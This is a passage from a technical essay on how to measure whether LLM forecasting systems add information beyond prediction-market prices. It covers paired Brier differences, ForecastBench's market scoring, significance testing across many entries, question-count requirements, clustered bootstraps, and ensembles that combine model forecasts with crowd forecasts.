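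The models also differed in how much the full system helped once they had the price. For GPT-5, the full system improved the score from 0.074 to 0.058 without the price but made no difference when the model had the price. Its searches may have found only what traders already knew, or the model may have stayed close to the price whatever it found. Gemini 3.1 Pro still improved from 0.034 to 0.023 when it had the price, so its searches probably added something the price did not reflect.

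The improvement on market questions is unlikely to be random variation between runs. ForecastBench's dataset questions have no market price to show, and on those questions the full system's scores with and without the price setting differed by at most 0.5 points on the Brier Index, compared with 3 to 8 points on market questions.

The agent may still have seen the price in the runs that left it out of the prompt. Murphy built tools that retrieve past prices from Polymarket and Manifold. One footnote says these tools were disabled because they didn't seem to help, but another says the agent had access to them, and the list of default settings includes them. If they were active, the agent could have looked up the missing price. Either way, it had access to news stories that quoted odds.

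AIA's system beat the market price without seeing it and none of Murphy's systems did, but much of this difference may come from the questions. The price scored 0.096 on AIA's set and 0.034 on Murphy's, where the market was usually confident and right. Murphy also found that the market questions in these two rounds were easier than those in ForecastBench as a whole. A system can perform equally well on both sets, relative to what is knowable, and still beat the price only on AIA's.

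### Improving on a price the model has seen

A model that has seen the market price still adds information if its adjustments to that price tend to go in the right direction. Suppose the market price is 60%, and the model finds a recent court filing and answers 75%. Somebody who has only the price would benefit from that forecast. But most of the 75% may come from the crowd, and nobody can tell whether the model would have answered 75% or 30% without seeing the price. A model can even improve on prices just by correcting the market's calibration.

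A forecast made without the price in the prompt is better evidence of independence. If it adds information, the model must have got that information elsewhere, though crowd opinion may still have reached it by another route. AIA's score of 0.085 comes from forecasts made without the price, while its 0.075 measures how well the system and the price work together.

In Murphy's test, three models beat the market, but only when they were given the market price. Their forecasts without the price were less accurate than the market, but a test of independence should use those forecasts, because a less accurate forecast can still add information. A team that wants the most accurate forecast can show its model the price, provided it first records the model's forecast without the price. If the team keeps only the second forecast, it can't work out afterwards how much of it came from the crowd.

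## Scoring a model against the price it was shown

When a model has seen the market price, its Brier score says little about its own contribution, because most of its accuracy may come from the price. Researchers can remove the price's share by subtracting the price's squared error from the model's on each question:

d = (M − Y)² − (C − Y)²

As before, M is the model's forecast, C is the price and Y is the outcome. A negative d means the model did better than the price. The average of d over many questions is the *paired difference*.

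Suppose the price is 60% and the model answers 75%. If the event happens, the model's squared error is 0.0625 and the price's is 0.16, so d is −0.0975. If it doesn't happen, the errors are 0.5625 and 0.36, and d is +0.2025. The model loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right, so the move pays only if the event is likely enough. If the real chance is q, the expected difference is

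(M − q)² − (C − q)²

This is negative when q is closer to the model's forecast than to the price. In the example, it is zero when q is 67.5%, halfway between the two.

The paired difference is therefore a demanding test. If the event's real chance is 66%, the model moved in the right direction but still scores worse than the price on average. Somebody who had only the price could have gained by moving part of the way toward the model's forecast.

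The subtraction also removes much of the effect of question difficulty, since a surprising outcome worsens both scores. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses the same method for people in forecasting tournaments. It subtracts the Brier score of the median of the previous 11 forecasts, each by a different person.

A forecaster who submits the price unchanged gets a d of zero on every question. This score is the *copying baseline*. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) builds it into a benchmark that compares AI agents with Polymarket prices, so that an agent gains nothing by repeating the market price.

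Subtracting the price's score shows which forecasters beat the price, but it doesn't change the ranking of forecasters who answered the same questions, because everyone's score shifts by the same amount. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by a group that builds forecasting systems, confirms this on 25 ForecastBench rounds. In the July 2024 round, the price scored 0.069 and beat all 130 model configurations. The best was GPT-4o with the price in its prompt, and 14 of the top 15 had also seen the price. Ranking the configurations by their paired difference from the price would still put the ones that best copied it first.

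### ForecastBench's market score

ForecastBench's entrants answer different questions, so the benchmark has to correct for difficulty. As Bastani and colleagues explain, it measures the difficulty of a market question by the market's own Brier score. On the Tournament leaderboard, the calculation has five steps:

1. About ten days before forecasts are due, ForecastBench records each question's market price. This is the shown price, which appears in the prompt.
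2. It takes a second price from the due date itself.
3. Once the question resolves, it subtracts the due-date price's squared error from the forecaster's.
4. It averages these differences and adds the due-date price's average squared error across all the market questions, which was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026.
5. It converts the result to the Brier Index.

A forecaster who repeated the due-date price would have a paired difference of zero and an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0769) = 72.3. The prompt showed an older price, so nobody could do this from the prompt alone. On the 3,175 questions for which both prices are known, the shown price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the due-date price had 0.0767. Copying the shown price instead of the due-date price therefore raises the Brier score by about 0.0076 and gives an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0845) = 70.9.

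These two figures come from *The copier line*, which the pseudonymous forum author Dominus published in August 2026 using ForecastBench's public data and code. The rule Dominus found in the code matches the one Bastani and colleagues describe. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), a later account of the forecasting system discussed above, gives the same formula from the Forecasting Research Institute's technical report. The Institute told Dominus that it uses the due-date price because Tournament entrants have tools.

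| Forecast | Paired difference from the due-date price | After adding 0.0769 | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | 0.0549 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |
| Due-date price, repeated | 0 | 0.0769 | 72.3 |
| Shown price, repeated | +0.0076 | 0.0845 | 70.9 |

The index changes over time even when the forecasts don't. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they made their forecasts in 2024. The index for repeating the due-date price fell from 76.3 to 72.3. Over the same period, the average squared error added in the fourth step rose by 37% as harder questions resolved. The same average is added to everyone's score on a given day, so the change can't affect the ranking, but it makes scores from different dates hard to compare.

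The index also gives forecasters a slightly flawed incentive. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* because few people can tell what a Brier score of 0.086 means, and they wrote that forecasters would still do best by reporting their true beliefs. A reader pointed out that on a single question the index is 100 × (1 − |M − Y|), so somebody who believes 70% maximises their expected score by answering 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction and explained that it doesn't affect the ranking. According to Murphy, the problem disappears as the number of questions grows.

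### What seeing the price is worth

ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Dominus found that seeing the price improved scores in 29 of 30 such runs, with a median improvement of about 16 index points across all 30. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price, little better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it.

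That is still below the copying baseline of 70.9, so the models would have scored higher by submitting the price unchanged, as GPT-4.5 nearly did.

These models had no search tools. For Murphy's full system, which could search, the price was worth only 3 to 8 points.

### 527 entries against the market

Dominus also calculated a paired difference for each of the 527 ForecastBench entries with at least 50 resolved market questions. To see how much luck could affect each result, Dominus used a bootstrap, which draws questions at random from an entry's set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original. The confidence interval covers the middle 95% of the averages from 2,000 such samples.

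After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better. Two beat it on uncorrected tests:

| Entry | Paired difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median (57 questions) | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were shown, but the test used the due-date price, which is more accurate. The choice of price matters for entries with scores close to the baseline. Of 273 entries on the published leaderboard, 239 scored no better than the due-date price would have, and 204 scored no better than the shown price. The remaining 69 did better than copying the shown price would have, though some may have been lucky.

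The due-date price is better for measuring added information because it dates from the same day as the forecasts. The superforecasters' results suggest how much better an entry can look against the older shown price. Dominus reports a median score of 0.083 for them and 0.100 for the due-date price on the 57 questions. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, which appears to use the shown price, reports 0.087 for the median and 0.131 for the market on 56 questions from the same round. The superforecasters' lead over the market is more than twice as large in the second comparison.

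The superforecasters had seen that price too. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Their lead therefore doesn't show how well they would have forecast without it.

The subtraction doesn't make different sets of questions perfectly comparable. About half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where a forecaster has little room to improve on the price. Entries did better relative to the market when the price was near 50%, so an entry with many such questions has an advantage. Dominus estimates that a typical mix of questions would have changed the superforecasters' result only slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

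### Correcting for many entrants

With 527 entries, some will beat the price by luck. An entry with no real edge will have a 95% interval entirely on the winning side of zero about 2.5% of the time. Dominus found 437 entries clearly worse than the market before any correction, which leaves 90 that might be about as good as the price. Two entries passed the uncorrected test, about as many as we would expect if none of the 90 had an edge.

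Dominus corrected for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the share of false findings among all reported findings below a chosen level, here 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/527. Every result up to the last one that passes counts as a finding. An entry that stands alone needs a p-value below about 0.0001, so Cassi's 0.004 is far too large. (The corrected count of losing entries, 442, is higher than the uncorrected 437 because the threshold rises when many tests succeed. By the 442nd entry it is 0.042.)

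With 2,000 bootstrap samples, the smallest p-value Dominus could measure was 0.0005, so a single entry could not have passed the correction however good it was. More samples would remove this limit but would be very unlikely to bring the p-value of 0.004 down to 0.0001.

Dominus argues that the tests of Cassi and the superforecasters need no correction because other people had already singled them out. The Forecasting Research Institute had named Cassi when it announced parity in July, and Good Judgment had defended the superforecasters in its reply. The argument works for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024. It is weaker for Cassi, because the Institute named Cassi's system after that system had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and Dominus's test used many of the same results.

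Picking the leader after seeing the scores can produce a large apparent edge. If 90 forecasters have no edge, their scores are independent, and each average has a standard error of 0.0086 (about the superforecasters' figure), the best of them will typically finish about 2.5 standard errors ahead of the market, at −0.021. Cassi's result is close to that, at −0.0220. This doesn't show that Cassi was lucky, because real entries are not independent and many have answered far more questions. A cleaner test would use only questions that the system forecast after the July announcement.

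### How many questions a test needs

The superforecasters' interval helps determine how large a test should be. This 95% interval is 0.0338 wide, or about 3.92 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.0086. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual values, s, divided by the square root of their number, so with 57 questions s is about 0.0086 × √57 = 0.065.

Suppose a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a real edge at the usual 5% significance level. The number of independent questions needed is

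n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / edge)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, known as the test's power. The table gives the results for two values of s:

| Real improvement in Brier score | Questions needed if s = 0.065 | Questions needed if s = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1,325 | 7,056 |
| 0.01 | 331 | 1,764 |
| 0.02 | 83 | 441 |

Halving the edge quadruples the number of questions needed. An edge of 0.005 requires about 1,300 questions even with the smaller s, which is more than five full ForecastBench rounds of 250 market questions each.

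The value of s depends on how far the model moves from the price. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that for an event with chance q, the standard deviation of d is

2 × |M − C| × √(q(1 − q))

A model that moves 15 points from the price on an even-chance event has an s of 0.15. One that moves 10 points on an event with a 10% chance has an s of 0.06, close to the superforecasters' value. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov assume 15-point moves on even-chance events and calculate that detecting an edge of 0.005 takes 5,567 questions. Their figure is lower than the table's 7,056 because they test only whether the model is better than the market, which takes fewer questions than testing for a difference in either direction.

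They also simulated a tournament of 50 rounds with seven markets each. Three of the simulated agents based their forecasts on the events' true probabilities, with some error, and beat the market by 0.003 to 0.005. None of these leads was statistically significant, so a researcher with 350 questions could easily conclude that such an agent added no information beyond the market price.

The superforecasters' round was much smaller, with 57 questions. If their real edge is 0.0173, a test of that size had only about an even chance of detecting it. For an 80% chance, the edge would have to be about 0.024. Significant results from small tests also exaggerate the edge. With 57 questions, an estimate has to reach about 0.017 to be significant, so if the real edge were 0.01, any significant result would overstate it by at least 70%.

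Murphy's comparison with the crowd price has a similar problem. On 200 market questions, the best version of the system had an index of 83.8 and the price had 81.5, an edge of about 0.008 in Brier score that was not significant. If the system's paired differences vary as much as the superforecasters', 200 questions give only about a 40% chance of detecting an edge of that size, so the result is weak evidence either way.

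Without pairing, these tests would need far more questions. Suppose the squared errors of the model and of the market each have a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions. If a researcher scored the two on separate sets of questions, detecting an edge of 0.005 would take about 14,000 questions in each set.

### Repeated and related questions

These calculations assume that each question is a separate piece of evidence, but forecasting questions often overlap. Polymarket, for example, has offered contracts on whether Bitcoin would reach various prices in May 2026. A single jump in Bitcoin's price can settle several of them, so a model can get several wins from correctly forecasting that one jump.

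If questions come in groups of m, and the paired differences within a group have a correlation of ρ, then n questions are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, 1,300 questions are worth only about 433.

ForecastBench's dataset questions can overlap strongly. Murphy's 200 dataset questions produced 591 outcomes because each question resolves on several dates. Forty of the 200 asked about temperatures at French weather stations, whose readings have an average correlation of 0.93. Paired differences would probably be less correlated than temperatures, since a model can give each station a different forecast, but a warm week will still resolve many of these questions the same way.

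A *clustered bootstrap* takes this into account. The researcher groups questions that depend on the same event into a cluster, along with repeats of the same question from different rounds, and then draws whole clusters instead of single questions. If the Bitcoin contracts form a cluster, each sample includes either none of them or all of them, possibly more than once, so the interval reflects the chance that the jump would not have happened. Murphy uses this method for several comparisons, keeping all the outcomes of one question together.

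The same applies when several forecasters answer the same questions. In the July 2024 round, 23 superforecasters made about 700 forecasts on 56 market questions. A surprising outcome on one question affects everyone who answered it, so the data contain at most 56 independent pieces of evidence. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* therefore clusters its analysis of these forecasts by question.

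Deciding which questions belong in the same cluster takes judgement. Two questions about the same election clearly belong together, but a question about the election and one about share prices may also be related. A researcher can try narrower and broader clusters and check whether the conclusion changes.

Dominus's bootstrap drew questions one at a time, so its intervals are probably too narrow wherever questions overlap. This hardly affects the hundreds of entries that lost by a wide margin, but it could change the superforecasters' result. Their interval would include zero if it were about 10% wider. That would happen if most of their 57 questions came in pairs, with a correlation of only about 0.2 between the two questions' paired differences.

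## Adding the model to the human forecast and measuring the gain

A model can score worse than the market price and still improve it. Dominus found 442 ForecastBench entries significantly worse than the price, but that result doesn't show how many of them would have made the price more accurate in a weighted average. To find out, researchers combine the two forecasts into an *ensemble* and compare its score with the crowd's:

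E = (1 − w)C + wM

Here C is the crowd forecast, M is the model's forecast and w is the *ensemble weight*, the model's share of the average. If w is 0.25, a crowd forecast of 60% and a model forecast of 80% combine to 65%.

### The averaging formula

The ensemble's error on a question is the same weighted average of the two forecasters' errors:

E − Y = (1 − w)(C − Y) + w(M − Y)

Squaring this produces a term that multiplies the two errors together. The disagreement, M − C, is the difference between the two errors, so we can rewrite that term using the squared disagreement. Averaged over all questions, the result is

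ensemble's Brier score = (1 − w) × crowd's score + w × model's score − w(1 − w) × D

where D is the mean squared disagreement, the average of (M − C)². The first two terms are a weighted average of the two scores. The third is a reduction that grows with the disagreement. The formula is exact for any set of forecasts and outcomes.

The weight that makes the ensemble's score as low as possible is

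best w = ½ − (model's score − crowd's score) / (2D)

and at that weight the ensemble improves on the crowd by

gain = w² × D

Tiwari and colleagues call this gain combination value. For Model B from the first section, the price was always 50% and the model always answered 90% or 10%, so they always differed by 40 points and D was 0.16. The price and the model both scored 0.25, so the best weight is ½ and the gain is 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.04, which lowers the score to 0.21. If a model copies the price, D is zero and no weight changes the score.

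### Why a less accurate model can help

The best weight is positive whenever the model's score exceeds the crowd's by less than D. A model that is clearly worse than the crowd can therefore be more useful than one that matches it. Suppose the crowd scores 0.100:

| | Model's score | D | Typical disagreement | Best weight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that stays close to the crowd | 0.100 | 0.002 | 4 points | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
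| Less accurate model that often disagrees | 0.120 | 0.050 | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.0045 |

The second model is 20% less accurate than the first but improves the crowd forecast nine times as much. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise notes that a weaker forecaster with uncorrelated errors can improve a pool more than a stronger but redundant one.

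However, Tiwari and colleagues show that the best weight is positive only if the model's disagreements with the existing forecast tend to point towards the outcome. Adding random noise to a model's forecasts raises D and the model's Brier score by the same amount. If noise adds 0.02 to both for the second model in the table, its best weight falls from 0.30 to 0.21 and the gain falls from 0.0045 to 0.0032.

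### Fitting the weight on other questions

The best weight depends on the outcomes, so nobody knows it in advance. A researcher who fits the weight and measures the gain on the same questions will almost always find a gain, because w²D cannot be negative.

If a model only adds random noise to the price, its true best weight is zero. But in any finite set of questions, the noise will correlate slightly with the outcomes, positively or negatively, and fitting the weight to that correlation produces a false gain. If the fit allows negative weights, the false gain is on average about the crowd's Brier score divided by the number of questions, or 0.001 for a crowd that scores 0.10 on 100 questions. On new questions, the fitted weight would make the forecast worse by about the same amount. Each additional model in the fit adds another false gain of this size.

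Researchers therefore fit the weight on one set of questions and measure the gain on another. In a leave-one-out test, they fit the weight on all the questions except one, score the ensemble on that one, and repeat this for every question. This means the weight for a forecast also draws on questions whose outcomes were not yet known when the forecast was made. Tiwari and colleagues used a stricter method. For each forecast, they fitted the weights only on questions whose outcomes were already known on the forecast date, and they left the existing forecast unchanged until 150 questions had resolved.

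### AIA's ensemble on liquid markets

The best-known positive result comes from *AIA Forecaster*. The researchers fitted a regression of the outcome on the system's forecast and the market price, with weights that could not be negative and had to add up to one. This is the same as choosing the w that minimises the ensemble's Brier score. They then measured the ensemble's accuracy with a leave-one-out test:

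| | System | Price | Weight on the system (95% interval) | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610 forecasts on liquid markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.106 |
| 76 ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.079 |

*AIA Forecaster* doesn't give D, but for the liquid markets the averaging formula lets us recover it from the unrounded scores, 0.1258 and 0.1106:

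D = (0.1258 − 0.1106) / (1 − 2 × 0.33) = 0.045

The gain should then be 0.33² × 0.045, or about 0.005, which would give the ensemble a Brier score of 0.1057, compared with 0.1106 for the price alone. This agrees with the reported 0.106, which is about 4% lower than the price's score.

This gain is uncertain because the data don't determine the weight precisely. With the same D, the gain would be only 0.0006 at a weight of 0.12, but 0.010 at a weight of 0.47. The true uncertainty is probably larger. The 1,610 forecasts come from 322 markets, with five dates for each, and *AIA Forecaster* doesn't say whether its bootstrap kept each market's forecasts together. If it resampled them individually, a correlation of about 0.4 between forecasts for the same market would be enough to extend the interval to zero. This was also a backtest, and the researchers' estimate of the distortion from leaked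 search results did not cover these markets.

The system's independence also depends on whether it had seen the price. *AIA Forecaster* does not explicitly state whether it had for the liquid markets, but the size of the disagreement suggests that it had not. The square root of 0.045 is 0.21, so the system typically differed from the price by about 21 percentage points. In the live test on similar markets, where the researchers withheld the price, the difference was 23 points.

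### The ForecastBench weight

The second row of the table seems even more favourable to the system. The fit gave the system 87% of the weight, and adding the price made its forecasts slightly worse. The researchers concluded that the price provided no signal beyond the system's forecasts.

But 0.075 is the system's score with the price in its prompt (it scored 0.085 without it). A high weight on that forecast is partly a weight on the price, so it isn't surprising that adding the price again didn't help. To test whether the price added information, the researchers would have had to combine it with the forecasts made without it. If those forecasts had differed from the price as much as on the liquid markets, with a D of 0.045, the best ensemble would have scored about 0.079, which is 0.006 better than the system's forecasts alone.

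The ForecastBench row also shows why the leave-one-out test matters. The averaging formula implies a D of about 0.029 and a best score of 0.0748 on the 76 questions used for the fit, slightly better than the system's 0.0753. But in the leave-one-out test, the ensemble scored 0.079. With so few questions, the error in estimating a single weight worsened the score by more than the ensemble could improve it.

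### An earlier ensemble with the crowd

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of this kind in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. They built a system around GPT-4 that searched for news, summarised the articles and averaged six forecasts. They tested it on 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, at up to five dates per question. The system scored 0.179 and the crowd 0.149. On an older set of questions, they had found that the best weighted average of the two forecasts gave the crowd four times the system's weight. That weighted average scored 0.146 on the test questions.

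With a weight of 0.2, these three scores imply a D of about 0.056, a best weight of about 0.23 and a gain of 0.003. The weight from the older questions was therefore close to the best one for the new ones. Halawi and colleagues give a standard error for each score but not for the difference between the ensemble and the crowd, so we can't tell how much of the gain could be luck.

The researchers also tested the system with parts removed. Three of its six forecasts came from a version of GPT-4 that they had trained further on examples of successful forecasting. Without that training, the system scored 0.186 and the ensemble 0.148. Without the training or the news search, the forecasts relied on GPT-4's own knowledge, which added almost nothing to the crowd forecast. The model scored 0.206 and the ensemble 0.150, slightly worse than the crowd alone. If that ensemble used the same four-to-one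 weighting, the best weight for the model works out to about 0.06, which would have improved the crowd's score by only 0.0002.

The system didn't receive the crowd's forecasts on the test questions, but its extra training used crowd forecasts, which makes its independence from the crowd harder to judge. Halawi and colleagues kept only training examples in which the model's forecast was more accurate than the crowd's and within 15 percentage points of it, and they used the average of the two forecasts as the target answer.

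The researchers also looked for conditions under which the system did relatively well, again on the older questions, and then tried them on the test set:

| Forecasts included | System | Crowd | Ensemble | Gain over crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.179 | 0.149 | 0.146 | 0.003 |
| Crowd between 30% and 70% | 0.238 | 0.240 | 0.233 | 0.007 |
| First three dates only | 0.186 | 0.162 | 0.159 | 0.003 |
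| At least five relevant articles | 0.175 | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.002 |
| All three conditions | 0.240 | 0.247 | 0.237 | 0.010 |

The ensemble in the first row uses the four-to-one weighting, and the others are described as plain averages. The gain was largest when the crowd was unsure. All three conditions held for only 22% of the forecasts. Halawi and colleagues call the system's lead over the crowd on those forecasts significant, but they report it as just over 1.5 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2.

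When the crowd forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.199 on the older questions against the crowd's 0.246, a lead of 0.047. On the test questions, its lead was only 0.002. Taking both the conditions and the reported scores from the older questions would have greatly overstated the system's advantage.

### Showing the model the crowd forecast

Instead of averaging, a researcher can give the model the crowd forecast and let it decide how far to move. Schoenegger and colleagues compared the two methods in their second experiment, on 31 Metaculus questions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 each made a forecast, learned the human median and then revised their answer:

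| | First forecast | After seeing the human median | Plain average of first forecast and median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Both models improved when they were given the human median, but averaging their first forecasts with it was more accurate. The difference was statistically significant for both models (p = 0.011 and p = 0.001). However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and they treated the three runs on each question as independent, which makes the p-values too small. They also didn't test the average against the human median alone, so the experiment shows which method of combining forecasts worked better but not whether the models added information.

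Tiwari and colleagues found the same pattern with newer models and far more questions. The combination value was 0.00153 when the models forecast independently, but only 0.00072 when they saw the existing forecast first. The models must have moved towards the crowd's forecasts unevenly, giving up some useful disagreements or keeping some that were not useful. If they had moved every forecast halfway, a researcher could have recovered the original gain by doubling the ensemble weight.

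*Forecasting Future Language* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used both methods together on 856 contracts from the prediction market Kalshi. Each contract was about whether a company would use a particular word in its next earnings call, the conference call in which managers discuss results with investors. A week before each call, GPT-5.1 received the market price, the transcript of the previous call and up to 100 news items. The researchers prompted it to start from the price and adjust it based on the text. The model scored 0.1470, worse than the price's 0.1402. An ensemble with 70% of the weight on the price, which the researchers call MixMCP, scored 0.1392.

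They write that the ensemble "consistently outperforms the market baseline", but the gain is only 0.001 and they give no interval for it. The three scores imply a D of about 0.014, so the model typically moved 12 points from the price and the ensemble less than 4. With moves of that size, the standard error of the gain is about 0.0009 even if all 856 contracts were independent. They were not, since they concerned only 70 calls. The result is compatible with no gain at all. (One passage gives the price's score as 0.1441, which would make the gain look five times as large, but the tables have 0.1402.)

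How the prompt presented the price mattered a good deal. The model scored 0.1674 when the prompt included the price as one more fact, with no instruction to start from it, and 0.1991 when the prompt left the price out. A forecast that much worse than the market can help only if D exceeds 0.059, a typical disagreement of more than 24 points. Kim and colleagues combined the price only with forecasts that had already used it, so their ensemble provides no evidence on whether adding a GPT-5.1 forecast made without the price would have improved on the price alone.

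### How the gain depends on the crowd

The same models can be useful beside one crowd forecast and useless beside another. Tiwari and colleagues fitted separate weights for each source of questions and found these gains over a recalibrated version of the existing forecast:

| Source | Questions | Gain in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| INFER (a forecasting platform) | 601 | 0.0048 |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0037 |
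| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0031 |
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0004 |

The interval for Polymarket, the only real-money market in the table, includes zero. The researchers also sorted questions within each source by the number of participants or the amount of trading. The four models' combined weight averaged 0.20 in the least active quarter of questions and 0.03 in the most active. The pattern remained after they controlled for the source, the time to resolution and how close the existing forecast was to 0% or 100%. A model may have less to add to the forecast in a busy market, although busy and quiet markets can also cover different kinds of events.

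AIA's weight of 0.33 on liquid markets looks surprisingly high next to 0.03. The most likely reason is that AIA's system could search for news and the four models could not. GPT-4's contribution in Halawi and colleagues' test also disappeared without news and extra training. Another reason may be that some of AIA's markets were not heavily traded. The minimum was 5,000 contracts traded, which is at most $5,000 if each contract pays one dollar.

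A market price can also add nothing to another forecast. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) compared 16 markets on weekly flu hospitalisations in early 2026 with the FluSight ensemble, which pools the forecasts of many disease-modelling teams. The mixture of the two with the best Brier score gave the market no weight. Sixteen related markets are a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that a market price is always the strongest forecast available. A language model that improved on these prices might have done so only by reading the FluSight forecasts.

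### Correlated errors among models

Several models might add more information than one, but only if they make different mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. By the formula given earlier for related questions, three forecasters with errors that similar provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

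Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which overstates how similar the models' judgements are. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster has a large error in the same direction. The Metaculus community scored 0.084 on these questions, so chance contributed at most about 0.084 to anyone's score. The models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. Even if chance contributed the full 0.084, it would produce a correlation of only about 0.5 between models whose errors were otherwise independent. The rest of the observed correlation must come from shared misjudgements or from information that all three models lacked.

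In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the forecasting company Mantic looked at which models are worth combining. They used 113 questions from a Metaculus bot tournament and five models, one of which they had trained specially for forecasting. They gave every model the same kind of research notes and scored all 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one.

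The best combination used two forecasts from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model, but excluding it lowered the best achievable score the most, by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other.

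Aitchison and colleagues explain this with an identity that Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in 1994. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of the members' forecasts. The averaging formula applies this identity to two forecasters with unequal weights. The evidence for Grok 4 in particular is weaker because the researchers used the same 113 questions to pick the best team and to score it, and they calculated no confidence intervals.

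Douven avoided the first of these problems by training two methods of combining fifteen models' forecasts on 160 older questions and testing them on 94 later ones. Both methods beat every individual model. The simpler one, a logistic regression that gives each model a fixed weight, did about as well as a neural network. Douven concludes that the benefit came from weighting a varied set of forecasts, not from anything more complicated. But most of the older questions had resolved before the latest training cutoffs, so the weights may partly reflect answers in some models' training data.

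Neither study included the crowd forecast in its ensembles, so neither measures added information. If a varied set of models makes the same mistakes as the crowd, which it may, averaging its forecast with the price achieves little. *TimeSeek* comes closer to measuring added information because it compares the errors of ten models with those of market prices the models had not seen, on 150 Kalshi markets at five dates each. The correlation between the size of a model's error and the size of the market's ranged from 0.19 to 0.41, so the two were often wrong on different questions. The best average of two models was still less accurate than the market, but the researchers didn't average any model with the price.

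The averaging formula shows that this would have helped. With search, Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score 6.8% higher than the market's. It differed from the price by more than 20 points on 303 of its 750 forecasts, so D was at least 0.016. The model's score exceeded the market's by less than D unless the prices scored worse than about 0.237, which is barely better than always answering 50%. Some weighted average of Claude's forecasts and the prices must therefore have beaten the prices alone on these markets. That doesn't establish a gain on new questions, where someone would have to choose the weight before knowing the outcomes.

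## Telling new information from recalibration and noise reduction

Averaging a model's forecast with a market price can improve accuracy even if the model adds no new information. If prices are always too close to 50%, averaging in a model's more extreme forecasts moves them in the right direction. If prices have random errors, averaging them with another forecast cancels some of the error. Ensembles have so far improved Brier scores by a few thousandths of a point, which is small enough for either effect to explain.

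Correcting a steady bias in the crowd's forecast does not count as added information, but cancelling its random error is harder to classify. A model's forecast that cancels random error adds information in the statistical sense, because it helps someone who has only the crowd's forecast. A second group of people might have helped just as much, though, so the gain doesn't show that the model used information the crowd lacked.

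### How far crowd forecasts are from calibrated

The Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate reliability, resolution and uncertainty, a researcher groups forecasts by their stated probability. Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Resolution measures how much the groups' event frequencies differ from the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on the overall frequency and is 0.25 when half of all events happen.

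*Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* (Decker, 2026) compares two sports markets. One gives every team a 50% chance, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless. The other is certain about every game and wrong about 1% of them, so it is slightly miscalibrated but far more informative. Its Brier score is 0.0001 (calibration error) − 0.2401 (resolution) + 0.25 (outcome uncertainty) = 0.01.

Recalibration can improve only the reliability part of the Brier score, so that part is the most a model could gain from recalibration alone. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* reports reliability of 0.024 for political contracts on the prediction market Kalshi, 0.001 for entertainment, and less than 0.0005 for sports, finance, weather and cryptocurrencies. The political prices had a Brier score of 0.119, so the right recalibration would have removed about a fifth of it. That reduction is nearly five times the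 gain from AIA's ensemble on liquid markets.

To describe the bias, the same study regresses outcomes on prices using log-odds:

log-odds of the event = a + b × (log-odds of the price)

With perfect calibration, a is 0 and b is 1. A slope b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. These are some of the slopes on Kalshi, by how long before the contract closed the trade took place:

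| Domain | 12–24 hours | 2 days to a week | A week to a month | Over a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
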